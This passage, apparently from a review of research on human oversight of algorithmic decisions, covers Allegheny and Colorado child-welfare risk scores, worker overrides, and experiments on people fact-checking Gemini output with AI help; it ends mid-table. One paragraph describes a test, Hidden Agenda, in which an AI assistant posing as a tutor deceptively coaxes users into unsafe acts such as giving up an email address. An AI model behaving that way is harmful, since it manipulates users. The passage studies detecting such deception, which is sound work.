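Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of starting point. Rittenhouse and colleagues' data begin in 2010, while the other studies' begin in 2015. The gap was also unusually small in the last full quarter before the launch, so the tool seems to have had no effect if that quarter is the only baseline. Chance could also move the estimated change by about 2.5 points in either direction in a sample the size of De-Arteaga and colleagues'.

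The effect may also have faded. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated the gap year by year and found that it narrowed sharply in 2016, then partly widened again. The reduction lasted among high-scoring referrals, so the evidence for a lasting effect is stronger for them than for the hotline as a whole.

Changes to the county's other policies complicate any before-and-after comparison. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the launch did not coincide with other changes to screening. But *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned, lists several. For example, the county had required a field screen for households with a child under 7, and it lowered that age to under 4. Such a change would distort the estimate only if it affected Black and white families differently. It also seems unlikely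 to explain an effect concentrated among the highest scores.

Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the mandatory flag, which is plausible for the later years. But in the first 17 months, the software fault hid most of the flags and staff still screened in the affected referrals about as often, so the flag is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Rittenhouse and colleagues use a better comparison for foster care. Their control group is the referrals that the county must investigate by law, which the tool could not affect. This accounts for any general change in how often the county took Black and white children from their homes. Relative to this group, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, or 48 percent, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level. Investigators never see the score, so any effect of the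 tool must come from a change in which families they visit.

### Whether decisions improved

Staff could have narrowed the gap by making worse decisions, for example by investigating white families who did not need it. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted missed cases, in which staff screened out a referral and a child from it entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of referrals involving white children, and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of those involving Black children. Investigations that substantiated no allegation also became 18 percent less common in both groups. Over the same period, such investigations became more common among the referrals that the county had to investigate, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the fall.

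Missed cases fell more among white children, which suggests that the tool narrowed the gap partly by bringing more high-risk white families under investigation. The smaller gap did not necessarily make a Black family with a high score less likely to be investigated.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince draw more cautious conclusions from a comparison of about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 34,000 from after it. Their method extends the earlier trend and measures how far the later results depart from it. They counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action or if another referral followed within 60 days. By that measure, screen-ins became more accurate, but some of the improvement faded, and more quickly for Black children. Screen-outs may have become slightly less accurate.

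GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the Cheng and Stapleton research, reports that the county based its claim that the tool reduced disparities on a 2019 study by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, in which the racial gap fell from 9 points to 7. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found that screen-in rates had been falling before the launch, and that the tool and its accompanying policies halted the decline, especially for Black children. If the earlier trends had continued, the gap might have narrowed more without the tool.

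The two evaluations also differ on whether screeners became more consistent with one another. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in the variation among 11 regular screeners, although they thought their sample was probably too small to detect one. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 29 screeners and found that the racial gaps in their decisions varied less from screener to screener after the tool launched. Some of these screeners may have handled as few as 20 calls in each period, so part of the variation between them was probably due to chance.

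### Overrides by bail judges

Bail judges, who decide whether defendants must stay in jail until trial, have a worse record with overrides than hotline staff do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10 percent did better. It also found that most judges' overrides were no better than random. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied Kentucky, where the policy recommended the same treatment for Black and white defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode the recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants without a cash bond more often when the defendant was Black. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the study, judges' decisions with the algorithm were more racially unequal than either its recommendations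 or their own earlier decisions without it.

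## Randomised trials of showing workers the score

The Allegheny studies compare decisions from different years or rely on a software fault that didn't occur at random. A randomized trial avoids both problems. If chance decides which families' scores appear on the screen, the two groups of families should be alike in other respects. Researchers can also score the control families without showing workers the results, then compare how workers treated families with the same score when they saw it and when they didn't. Three research groups have run such trials in child welfare agencies.

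### Hospital visits in a Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a trial that ran for 17 months from November 2020 in a large Colorado county, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County. The county's tool comes from the group that developed Allegheny's. It relies mostly on a family's past contact with child welfare and uses no information about the new allegation. On weekday mornings, teams of about five workers hear each allegation read aloud, look up the score if they wish, and discuss the referral until they all agree. They screen in about 30 percent of referrals.

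The sample contains 4,681 children. When a household first came before a team, the software assigned it to the scored group or the control group, and the household was meant to stay in that group for later referrals. The children averaged 2.2 referrals during the trial, so a control family could come back several times without any team seeing its score. Teams did not have to open the tool, but they wrote the score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

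Earlier studies mostly judged screening by what the agency did later, such as placing a child in foster care. Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state. For each child they counted six kinds of visit, starting 30 days after the referral: high-priority admissions, injuries, emergency visits that ordinary care could have prevented, exposure to drugs or alcohol, assault or self-harm, and diagnoses of maltreatment. They put the six counts on the same scale and averaged them into a "harm index", in which a rare diagnosis of maltreatment carries as much weight as a common injury.

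The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the scored group (p = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for those who did not. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 per 100 children to 13 (p = 0.068), but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of over 40 percent to no change.

These estimates have changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version of *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025), put the fall in injuries at 29 percent for the same number of children. An abstract for *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), an American Economic Association conference session, put it at 32 percent and reported that teams with the tool investigated fewer high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills later traced the investigation result to 544 children whose referrals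 had gone to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool, and removed those children from the sample.

The trial was registered in advance with the AEA RCT Registry (2020), a public database of economics experiments. The registration listed the hospital outcomes but not how they would be combined. Other ways of combining them also point to less harm, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.10. Because of errors in the randomization software, 238 children had to be dropped. Another 80 moved from the control group to the scored group partway through. In the least favorable case, where none of those 80 had any of the relevant hospital visits, the estimate shrinks to 0.04 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.10.

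The difference was largest among the 1 percent of children with the highest harm index, about 47 in all. They made up 1.5 percent of the control group but only about 0.6 percent of the scored group. Because this result depends on so few children, a second trial could produce a quite different one. The score probably reduced harm, but it is hard to say by how much.

### Predicted risk and the benefit of investigating

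Teams shown the score did not investigate more families overall than teams without it, and the screen-in rate was about the same in both groups at every score. The fall in hospital visits therefore can't be the result of teams simply following the score.

Teams seem instead to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The main evidence comes from the referrals they closed. Random assignment made the two groups of children alike at the start, and the county did not investigate closed referrals in either group, so if the screened-out children fared better when teams had the score, the teams must have been closing safer cases. The harm index for screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group whose teams had the score, a difference that narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level. Investigators, who had not been told the scores, also found existing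 injuries on 11 percent of the screened-in children in that group, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

Grimon and Mills think the teams were considering something that the score does not measure. The score estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care. A team deciding whether to send an investigator also needs to know how much the visit would help:

benefit of investigating = expected harm without an investigation − expected harm with one

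Suppose one child has a 30 percent chance of serious injury, but a caseworker already visits every week, so another investigation would reduce the chance only to 28 percent. A second child has a 12 percent chance, and an investigation would reduce it to 4 percent. The first child is at higher risk, but investigating 100 families like the second child's would prevent eight serious injuries, compared with two for 100 families like the first child's.

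Cases like the first child's are probably common. In the Colorado trial, 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the year before the referral. State law also prevents the county from investigating a family based only on its history if the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect. So a team that closes a referral with a score of 19 may still accept that the family is at high risk.

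A score that teams didn't follow could still have helped them by freeing their attention, according to the paper. Workers could look up nearly all the information behind the score themselves, but a long family history takes effort to digest. With the score as a summary, they may have been able to think harder about the new allegation and what had changed at home.

The meeting notes fit this account. With the score available, 63 percent of notes mentioned custody or the other children in the family, up from 59 percent. The share with words about time or change, such as "new" or "prior", rose from 65 to 69 percent. Discussions took about as long as before. The fall in harm also came almost entirely from difficult referrals, those whose notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear". The harm index fell by 0.10 standard deviations for the children in these referrals, about half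 of the total, and did not change for the rest.

A change of four percentage points in word use is weak evidence of how people were thinking. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score just reminded teams to consider the family's history. Teams also opened the tool for control families and recorded that there was no score, so checking the tool does not explain the difference. The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11 percent of the scored group, and these children fared about the same as the control group. That suggests the number mattered, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

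The trial is less informative about race than the Allegheny records, because only 170 of the children were Black. Control teams investigated low-scoring Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap almost vanished when teams had the score. But some groups in this comparison had little more than 20 children, and the preregistered version of the test showed no significant change.

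### What the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore used the control group to estimate what would happen if it did. They assumed the algorithm would screen in the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, to match the teams' own rate, and grouped the children by the team's decision and the one the algorithm would have made.

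| | Algorithm would screen in | Algorithm would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Team screened in | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have fared no worse without the investigation |
| Team screened out | Subtract an assumed benefit from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right favors the algorithm because it treats the investigations that the algorithm would have skipped as useless. Nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped the children in the bottom left, so the study tested a range of benefits. As long as the benefit was below one standard deviation of the harm index, teams with the score did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm. One standard deviation is large, about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not.

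The difference is well within the margin of error, so the estimate does not establish the paper's conclusion, stated in its abstract, that teams with the score would beat the algorithm. Given how generous the assumptions were, it does suggest that letting the algorithm decide would have gained little. The algorithm also had no information about the current allegation, which the agency left out partly to keep workers' expertise central. A model given that information might do better alone, and a team might find it harder to improve on its predictions.

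A second exercise tests whether the county should have required teams to investigate the highest scores, a stricter version of Allegheny's mandatory flag. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so teams were evidently missing some children in serious danger. When teams could see the score, the index for such children was only 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.07 for the difference). Requiring teams to investigate these children would therefore have caught fewer missed cases once they had the score, and it would have led to many extra investigations.

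### Trials in Northampton and Douglas counties

In Northampton County, decisions did move towards the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial there covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. The trial randomized whether supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual case records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children with the highest predicted risk and made little difference for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell.

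Fewer referrals may mean that children were safer, but some of the fall could come from the placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that callers had reported. Referrals are also a noisy measure of harm. In the Colorado trial, repeat referrals did not fall significantly even though hospital visits did. Reports from the police fell by about 12 percent and reports from schools rose by about 8 percent, but either change could be due to chance.

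Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. That is reassuring, but a trial with a few thousand referrals can easily miss a moderate change in a racial gap.

The third trial took place in Douglas County, Colorado. The county introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long experiment, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the trial. Randomly selected teams could open the score, but were supposed to do so only after discussing the referral and reaching an initial view.

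The effects on decisions were small. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), which all three of the trial's evaluators co-wrote. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the tool also cut processing time by about 5 percent per referral. In the meetings that Eiermann and colleagues transcribed, a referral took about 12 minutes on average, so the saving would be a little over half a minute.

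The trial could provide little evidence on whether children were safer, mainly because it randomized teams each day instead of families. A family whose first referral went to a team without the score might be referred again three months later and get a team with it. If the odds were even each time, half of families would have had a decision made with the score after one referral, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three. According to Grimon and Mills, returning families made up most of the referrals.

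This hardly affects a comparison of the decisions made at each meeting, but it blurs any comparison of what happened to families over the following year, because many in the control group would have had scored decisions by then. Sorting families by whether any team had seen their score would not help, because the families with the most referrals would be the most likely to have had a scored decision, and they probably had the most serious problems to begin with.

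The pandemic also disrupted the agency's work and moved team meetings online, and the trial had too little usable data to detect effects on later outcomes. Its uncertain results therefore don't contradict the fall in hospital visits in the other Colorado county.

### Wrong scores and second opinions

Since the computer also scored the control families, these trials can measure average deference, which is hard to do with Allegheny's records. Colorado's larger trial found no shift in screening towards the score, Douglas County's found a slight one for high-risk referrals, and Northampton's found more services and placements for the riskiest children. The trials involved different decisions made by different people, and Larimer's workers had also practiced on examples meant to keep them from relying on the score alone.

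None of the trials can show how often workers caught a wrong score, because the researchers neither planted errors nor identified scores that were wrong by accident. The average effect doesn't show this either, because workers can do better overall with a score and still miss more of its mistakes, like the labeler in the earlier example. AI developers can randomly withhold a model's output from labelers in the same way, and they can also plant errors without putting a child at risk.

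The Colorado trial comes closest to a test of this kind because it used records of children's hospital visits before the referral, which neither the teams nor the model could see. Among children scoring 16 to 20, control teams tended to investigate those with less past harm than those they screened out. This tendency disappeared among teams that saw the score. But the children most likely to suffer from an omission error are those in danger despite a low score. In the lower-scoring three-quarters of the sample, past harm was too rare for the researchers to detect any effect.

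Even if a score helps workers make better decisions, it can make their judgments less independent. Suppose two reviewers look at every referral without a score, and the office investigates if either is worried. Each reviewer misses 20 percent of serious cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same case only 4 percent of the time, so the office misses 4 percent of serious cases. If both reviewers see the score, each might miss only 15 percent, but they might miss the same cases because the score underrates them. The office would then miss 15 percent of serious cases, even though each reviewer had improved.

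Reviewers' real mistakes would overlap only partly, and each reviewer could gain enough from seeing the score to make up for that overlap. But a supervisor in Allegheny County who checks a screener's recommendation sees the same score, and is less likely to catch a mistake that the score contributed to.

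## What workers say when the score disagrees with them

Counts of overrides don't record why a worker departed from the score. A screener who ignores a score of 19 may know something about the family that the model doesn't, or may just dislike being contradicted. To find out, some researchers have recorded screening meetings, sat beside workers at the hotline and interviewed them.

### Team meetings in Douglas County

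The child welfare agency in Douglas County, Colorado, videotaped its screening teams soon after it introduced a risk score. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 referrals. The meetings were part of the county's randomized trial, so only some of the teams could see the score.

For each referral, a team first went through the parents' court records and the children's history with the agency, then read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score opened it only after that discussion, and were supposed to consider it before making a final decision. The transcripts therefore show how workers viewed a family just before they saw the score, which the Allegheny records do not.

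Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of the score. In one, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. The score was high, at 16, and a worker urged the others to reconsider. The child had cuts that might have come from scratching, but the team could not be sure and screened the referral in. The model used only past records, so it had no information about the cuts. The high score seems to have made the team less willing to accept a harmless explanation for them.

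The other change followed a score of 20. Both changes were from screening out to screening in, which fits the slight shift seen in the wider trial for high-risk referrals.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether screening decisions were associated with the score. In a logistic regression, each extra point was associated with about 2 percent lower odds of a screen-in (coefficient -0.02, p = 0.72). That is indistinguishable from no association, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. If a referral had a 50 percent chance of a screen-in, one scoring 10 points higher could have a chance anywhere from 27 to 64 percent, within the margin of error.

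The transcripts are better evidence than the regression, since a team can agree with a score without having been influenced by it. But the article gives no count of how often the score disagreed with a team's first decision, so the share of disagreements that the two changes represent is unknown.

### How teams explained a surprising score

When the score agreed with them, workers said so and went on to the next referral. One remarked that a low score "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues found no case where anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision.

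Workers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One team, unsure about a complicated referral, opened the score, saw an 8 and was still unsure. Another worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how likely children with each score were to enter foster care within two years. The likelihood was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. Teams could have used these percentages to set a threshold for investigating, but nobody discussed them.

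Teams paid the most attention to a score when it contradicted them, but workers usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering the referral. Some said it gave too much weight to history. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems. Others blamed the score on a single factor, such as a parent's drinking. Workers also pointed to context the model lacked. They justified four screen-outs by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counselor.

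Some of these were good reasons, but workers also misunderstood the model. They often assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but the model did not use criminal records. In another case, they read a report that the parents had a drinking problem but had been sober for two weeks. They thought the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol". The model did not use the new report, so this explanation could be right only if alcohol also appeared in the family's earlier records.

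A mistaken explanation suggests that workers could explain away almost any score that surprised them, although the decision itself may still be right. In one meeting, a worker guessed that a referral would score 8, and it scored 15. After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the worker stuck with 8, and nobody looked for what the model might have picked up.

The workers knew researchers would study the recordings, so they may have argued more carefully or defended their decisions more firmly than usual. But they did not know the research questions, and they chatted freely about their personal lives. The tool was also new, and staff who had used it for years might respond differently. Nobody else can check the transcripts, because the county's agreement with Eiermann and colleagues forbids sharing them and requires that they eventually be destroyed.

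*A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (2023), by Farley, Loper and colleagues, describes a similar process in two county agencies, based on interviews, focus groups and seven observations. Teams compared the tool's prediction with their own discussion and did not always follow the prediction. Staff complained that it often had little to do with the new report or with what the law allowed them to investigate.

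### What Allegheny staff thought the score measured

Allegheny County's staff had used their tool for almost five years when researchers visited the hotline in July 2021. The researchers interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, and watched all but two of the supervisors at work. Two papers describe these visits, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) and the study of racial disparities by Cheng and colleagues. Both rely on the same 13 people, so neither independently confirms the other. The researchers saw screeners make only 7 recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions, so much of the evidence is what staff said about themselves.

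The county had deliberately told staff little about how the model worked because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work it out themselves by guessing scores before opening them, discussing odd ones with each other, and sometimes running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

Workers concluded that the score rose with the number of earlier reports, the family's use of public services and the number of people in the referral, and that it was higher for younger children. Kawakami and colleagues compared these beliefs with the model's documentation and found them broadly right, with some mistakes. For example, having more children in the referral lowered the score, and the model had stopped using welfare records in 2018. One screener said that the allegations had no effect on the score, then added two allegations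 to an existing referral, ran the tool again and saw the score go up.

Secrecy did not entirely prevent staff from adjusting the inputs. One participant avoided listing too many allegations if they seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. A score produced this way partly reflects the screener's own opinion, but a supervisor who sees that the score and the screener agree may mistake them for two independent judgments.

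Staff also looked for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge, a young child left alone or a parent on drugs, whereas the model predicts foster care placement over the next two years. Several told Cheng and colleagues that placement was a poor indicator of abuse. One said that many placements result from conflict between parents and children, and another said that the agency's own involvement makes removal more likely.

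A worker can therefore reject a score without thinking that its prediction is wrong. In one case the researchers observed, a judge asked the agency to look into the family of a child in custody. The family had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the referral because the child was already locked up and an investigation seemed pointless.

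In another case, a caller alleged that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool labeled the referral low risk, so the default was to screen it out. The screener planned to override the label because the allegation was serious and the family had one similar earlier report. This looks like a corrective override, although the researchers did not find out what happened to the girl.

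### Pressure to follow the score

Allegheny staff did not always feel free to disagree with the score. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the tool's mandatory flags. Staff knew of no official limit, but thought they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they occasionally followed the score against their own judgment. One worker explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

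Overriding a flag also meant writing an explanation, which staff found tedious. The explanations were partly meant to alert the tool's managers to possible errors, but staff said they often got no reply, or one explaining why the score was right. Some had stopped giving feedback.

Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less than before. The scores had improved after the county repaired the software, but staff may also have followed them more closely because they had grown tired of disputing them.

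Investigators, by contrast, sometimes complained to supervisors about visits they thought unnecessary. The researchers watched one supervisor close a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare investigators the work.

The pressure also affected referrals without a mandatory flag. The screen showed scores of 15 and above in red as high risk, and one screener wrongly believed that staff had to screen in every such referral. Another screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. But while a researcher watched, that screener switched from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it", even though the referral had no mandatory flag.

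This is only one person, but it is a reason to doubt other workers who said the score did not affect them. The switch would also not appear in the county's records, which would show only a screener agreeing with a high score.

Douglas County's tool had no mandatory flag, but one team there worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to screen out a referral "because of the score". Supervisors may see this kind of pressure as a benefit. In the agencies Farley and colleagues studied, supervisors in particular valued the tool as a source of accountability.

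### When the score and the worker make the same mistake

Workers' readiness to accept a score that matches their judgment may be a bigger problem than their resistance to one that contradicts it. All four Allegheny supervisors and some screeners said they used the score when they were unsure. One supervisor described having doubts about a referral, seeing a high score and feeling that it should "definitely" go to an investigator. The score made the supervisor more certain but added no detail about what was happening in the home.

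Agreement between a worker and the model is a good reason for confidence when they use different information, but both rely heavily on the agency's own records. Suppose a family has just moved from another state, where it had a long history of neglect. The worker finds no earlier reports, and the model gives a low score because it has no record of them either. If the worker takes that score as confirmation, nobody calls the other state to ask about the family.

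Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a team's first decision is wrong in 20 of 100 referrals and the score points the wrong way in 20. If both relied on the same incomplete records, they might both be wrong in 10 referrals, instead of the 4 or so expected if their errors were unrelated. Even if the team reviewed every disagreement and always reached the right answer, those 10 mistakes would remain because no disagreement would prompt a review.

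In both counties, workers were supposed to form their own view before opening the score, which should have kept it from influencing their first look at the referral. When the score matched their view, they had one less reason to look again. We don't know how many mistakes were missed this way, because neither set of observations covered what happened to the children afterwards.

It is also hard for an observer to tell why a worker agrees with the score. In a blog post for GroupLens, one of the researchers describes watching a worker read a report about a couple accused of neglecting their one-year-old. An earlier visit had found a clean house and a sober mother, but the father had said he was using drugs again. The worker opened the score, saw that it was high and decided to investigate. The father's admission might have been enough on its own, or the worker might not have investigated without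 the high score.

### What an override rate leaves out

An agency can't tell from its override rate alone whether its staff supervise a model well. A low rate could mean that the model is usually right or that staff fear the monthly meeting, and a high rate could come from workers who know their families or who won't change their minds. In Douglas County, a team that kept its decision because the family already had a social worker would add one override to the count, and so would a team that kept its decision because of a mistaken belief about criminal records.

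Judging overrides by later outcomes is also difficult. Cheng and colleagues examined 15,182 records of children whose assessed scores called for a mandatory flag. As in their overall comparison, they counted a screen-in as right if foster care or an early new referral followed, and a screen-out as right if neither did. Screening in all of these children would have been right 32.1 percent of the time, while staff's actual decisions, which included screening out 21 percent of the children, were right 37.5 percent. They took this to suggest that staff's discretion had made decisions more accurate.

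But fewer than a third of the children had either outcome, so by this measure closing a referral at random would be right about two-thirds of the time. If staff had picked the same share, 21 percent, at random, they would have been right in about 40 percent of cases, slightly more often than they were.

The improvement is not evidence that staff knew which scores to override, because overriding scores at random could have matched it. But this does not show that staff chose badly. Closing a referral may itself make another call within two months more likely, which would make their decisions look worse, and the data contained faulty identity numbers that the researchers later corrected.

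## Experiments with people who label or check AI output with AI help

Overrides at a child welfare hotline are hard to judge because nobody can be sure which scores were wrong about the child. Fact-checking is easier to study because researchers can establish in advance which sentences are true. They can then ask some people to judge the sentences alone and others to judge them with a model's help, and test for over-reliance by comparing the two groups on the sentences the model got wrong.

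### Fact-checking with nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues ran such an experiment with 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had checked each sentence, and their majority view served as the correct answer. The team recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

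The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google DeepMind had trained for this task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded any badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as final and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as the confidence figure. For example, if 30 of 40 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 75 percent.

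Over the full set, the assistant was right about 88 percent of the sentences and unaided participants about 75 percent. The main comparison of different kinds of help uses the 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was 62 percent or lower. On these, the assistant was right 60.5 percent of the time and unaided participants 67 percent.

The researchers divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's output. A "debate" group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Unlike Allegheny's screeners, these participants saw the assistant's output from the start.

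The table compares eight of the nine kinds of help against no help. The ninth, another display without a verdict, improved accuracy when the assistant was right and made no clear difference when it was wrong. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What participants saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% correct | 61.5% correct |
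| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79%) | No clear change (64%) |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
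| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Participants who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the verdict were right about 70 percent of the 280 sentences. They were right 86 percent of the time when the assistant was right, which implies that they were right only about 45 percent of the time when it was wrong. Every verdict was either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so being right about those sentences meant contradicting the assistant. Participants therefore caught about 45 percent of the wrong verdicts, roughly 16 percentage points fewer than the 61.5 percent they would have caught on their own.

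A verdict seems to do more harm when it comes with support such as an explanation or a confidence figure, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Participants who saw only the verdict also did somewhat worse when it was wrong, and the groups were small enough that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Both the tutorial and the screen warned participants that the assistant made mistakes and that they should be critical of it. The researchers also offered a bonus equal to an hour's wages to anyone who got at least 80 percent right. The bonus raised unaided participants' accuracy from 61 to 67 percent on the sentences that the assistant got wrong, but it did not reduce over-reliance among participants who could see the assistant's reasoning and verdict. Laziness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the over-reliance.

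The quotations gave the best results, probably because a quotation can help even when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a sentence says that two countries signed a treaty in 1848. The assistant finds a passage saying they signed it in 1848 and ratified it in 1849, confuses the two dates, and calls the sentence inaccurate. Someone who sees the passage without the verdict may well read it correctly. Allegheny's screeners were in a similar position when they could open the records behind a wrong score.

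But this result is not very secure. Quotations were one of nine kinds of help, and they raised overall accuracy from 67 to 73 percent, with a p-value of 0.023. Even if none of the nine had worked, the chance of at least one comparison reaching that p-value would have been almost one in five.

Search results alone and debate did no measurable good or harm. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored them. That is plausible for debate, which put about twice as much text on the screen as any other kind of help. It is less plausible for the search results, because the participants who saw them spent longer on each sentence than any other group. They may have read the results but learned little they couldn't have found with their own searches.

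The benefit of quotations also disappeared with practice. In a later round with people from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen to 74 percent, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with verdict, reasoning and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70 percent, though it had done little harm when people were beginners.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

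Jain and colleagues also tested a way to combine people's judgments with the assistant's without showing either one's answers to the other. They accepted the assistant's verdict whenever its confidence was above a set threshold and used people's judgments for the rest. At a threshold of 62 percent, people judge the 280 sentences described above, about 15 percent of the total.

People don't have to be better than the model overall for this to work. They only have to be better on the cases they receive:

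gain in accuracy = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − model's accuracy on them)

For the 280 sentences, the researchers replaced the assistant's answer with a majority vote among several unaided participants. The vote was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the assistant. Because these sentences made up 15 percent of the full set, overall accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. The method works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong, and if people don't find the same sentences just as hard. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

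When participants could see the assistant's quotations, combined accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. But people in that round could have taken part before, so practice may account for much of the increase. In the last round, practiced participants reached 90.3 percent without help and 90.5 percent with the quotations.

Routing by confidence protects people's judgments from the model's influence, but it leaves most of the model's output unchecked. The study's figures imply that about 125 of the assistant's roughly 236 wrong verdicts were above the threshold, so more than half of its mistakes would have gone unchecked. That may be acceptable if the aim is to produce as many correct labels as possible, but in an audit it would hide the mistakes the model is most confident about.

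### Two suggested answers to harder questions

Some of the same people tried a broader task than fact-checking one sentence at a time. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests. Rishub Jain led the project. The questions included graduate-level science, long reading passages, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and about 420 people from Prolific also answered the questions. The researchers dropped one test because the model got nearly every question on it right.

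On the 952 questions used for the final comparison, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and a majority vote among people was right 49.9 percent of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so a perfect method for choosing between the two answers would have reached 77.8 percent. The best routing method that Xu and colleagues tried reached 69.3 percent, or about four more correct answers than the model alone, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance.

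Low human accuracy was part of the reason, but the routing also often missed the questions where people could have helped. In the deception tests, where people could have helped most, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In one of these tests, Hidden Agenda, an assistant posing as a tutor tries to get the user to do something unsafe. People caught assistants that were coaxing users into handing over an email address, while the model caught suspicious links. These patterns come from a small number of conversations, but they suggest that routing cases by the kind of mistake likely to occur might work better than routing them by the model's confidence.

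The researchers then tested two kinds of help on questions where the model's confidence was low for that type of question. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, the model broke a question into smaller ones, people answered those the model had low confidence in, and the model put together a final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 122 of these questions, split by whether the model's most common answer was right.

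| | No help | Two suggested answers | Question in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5 | 60.9 | 35.8 |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3 | 24.6 | 20.5 |

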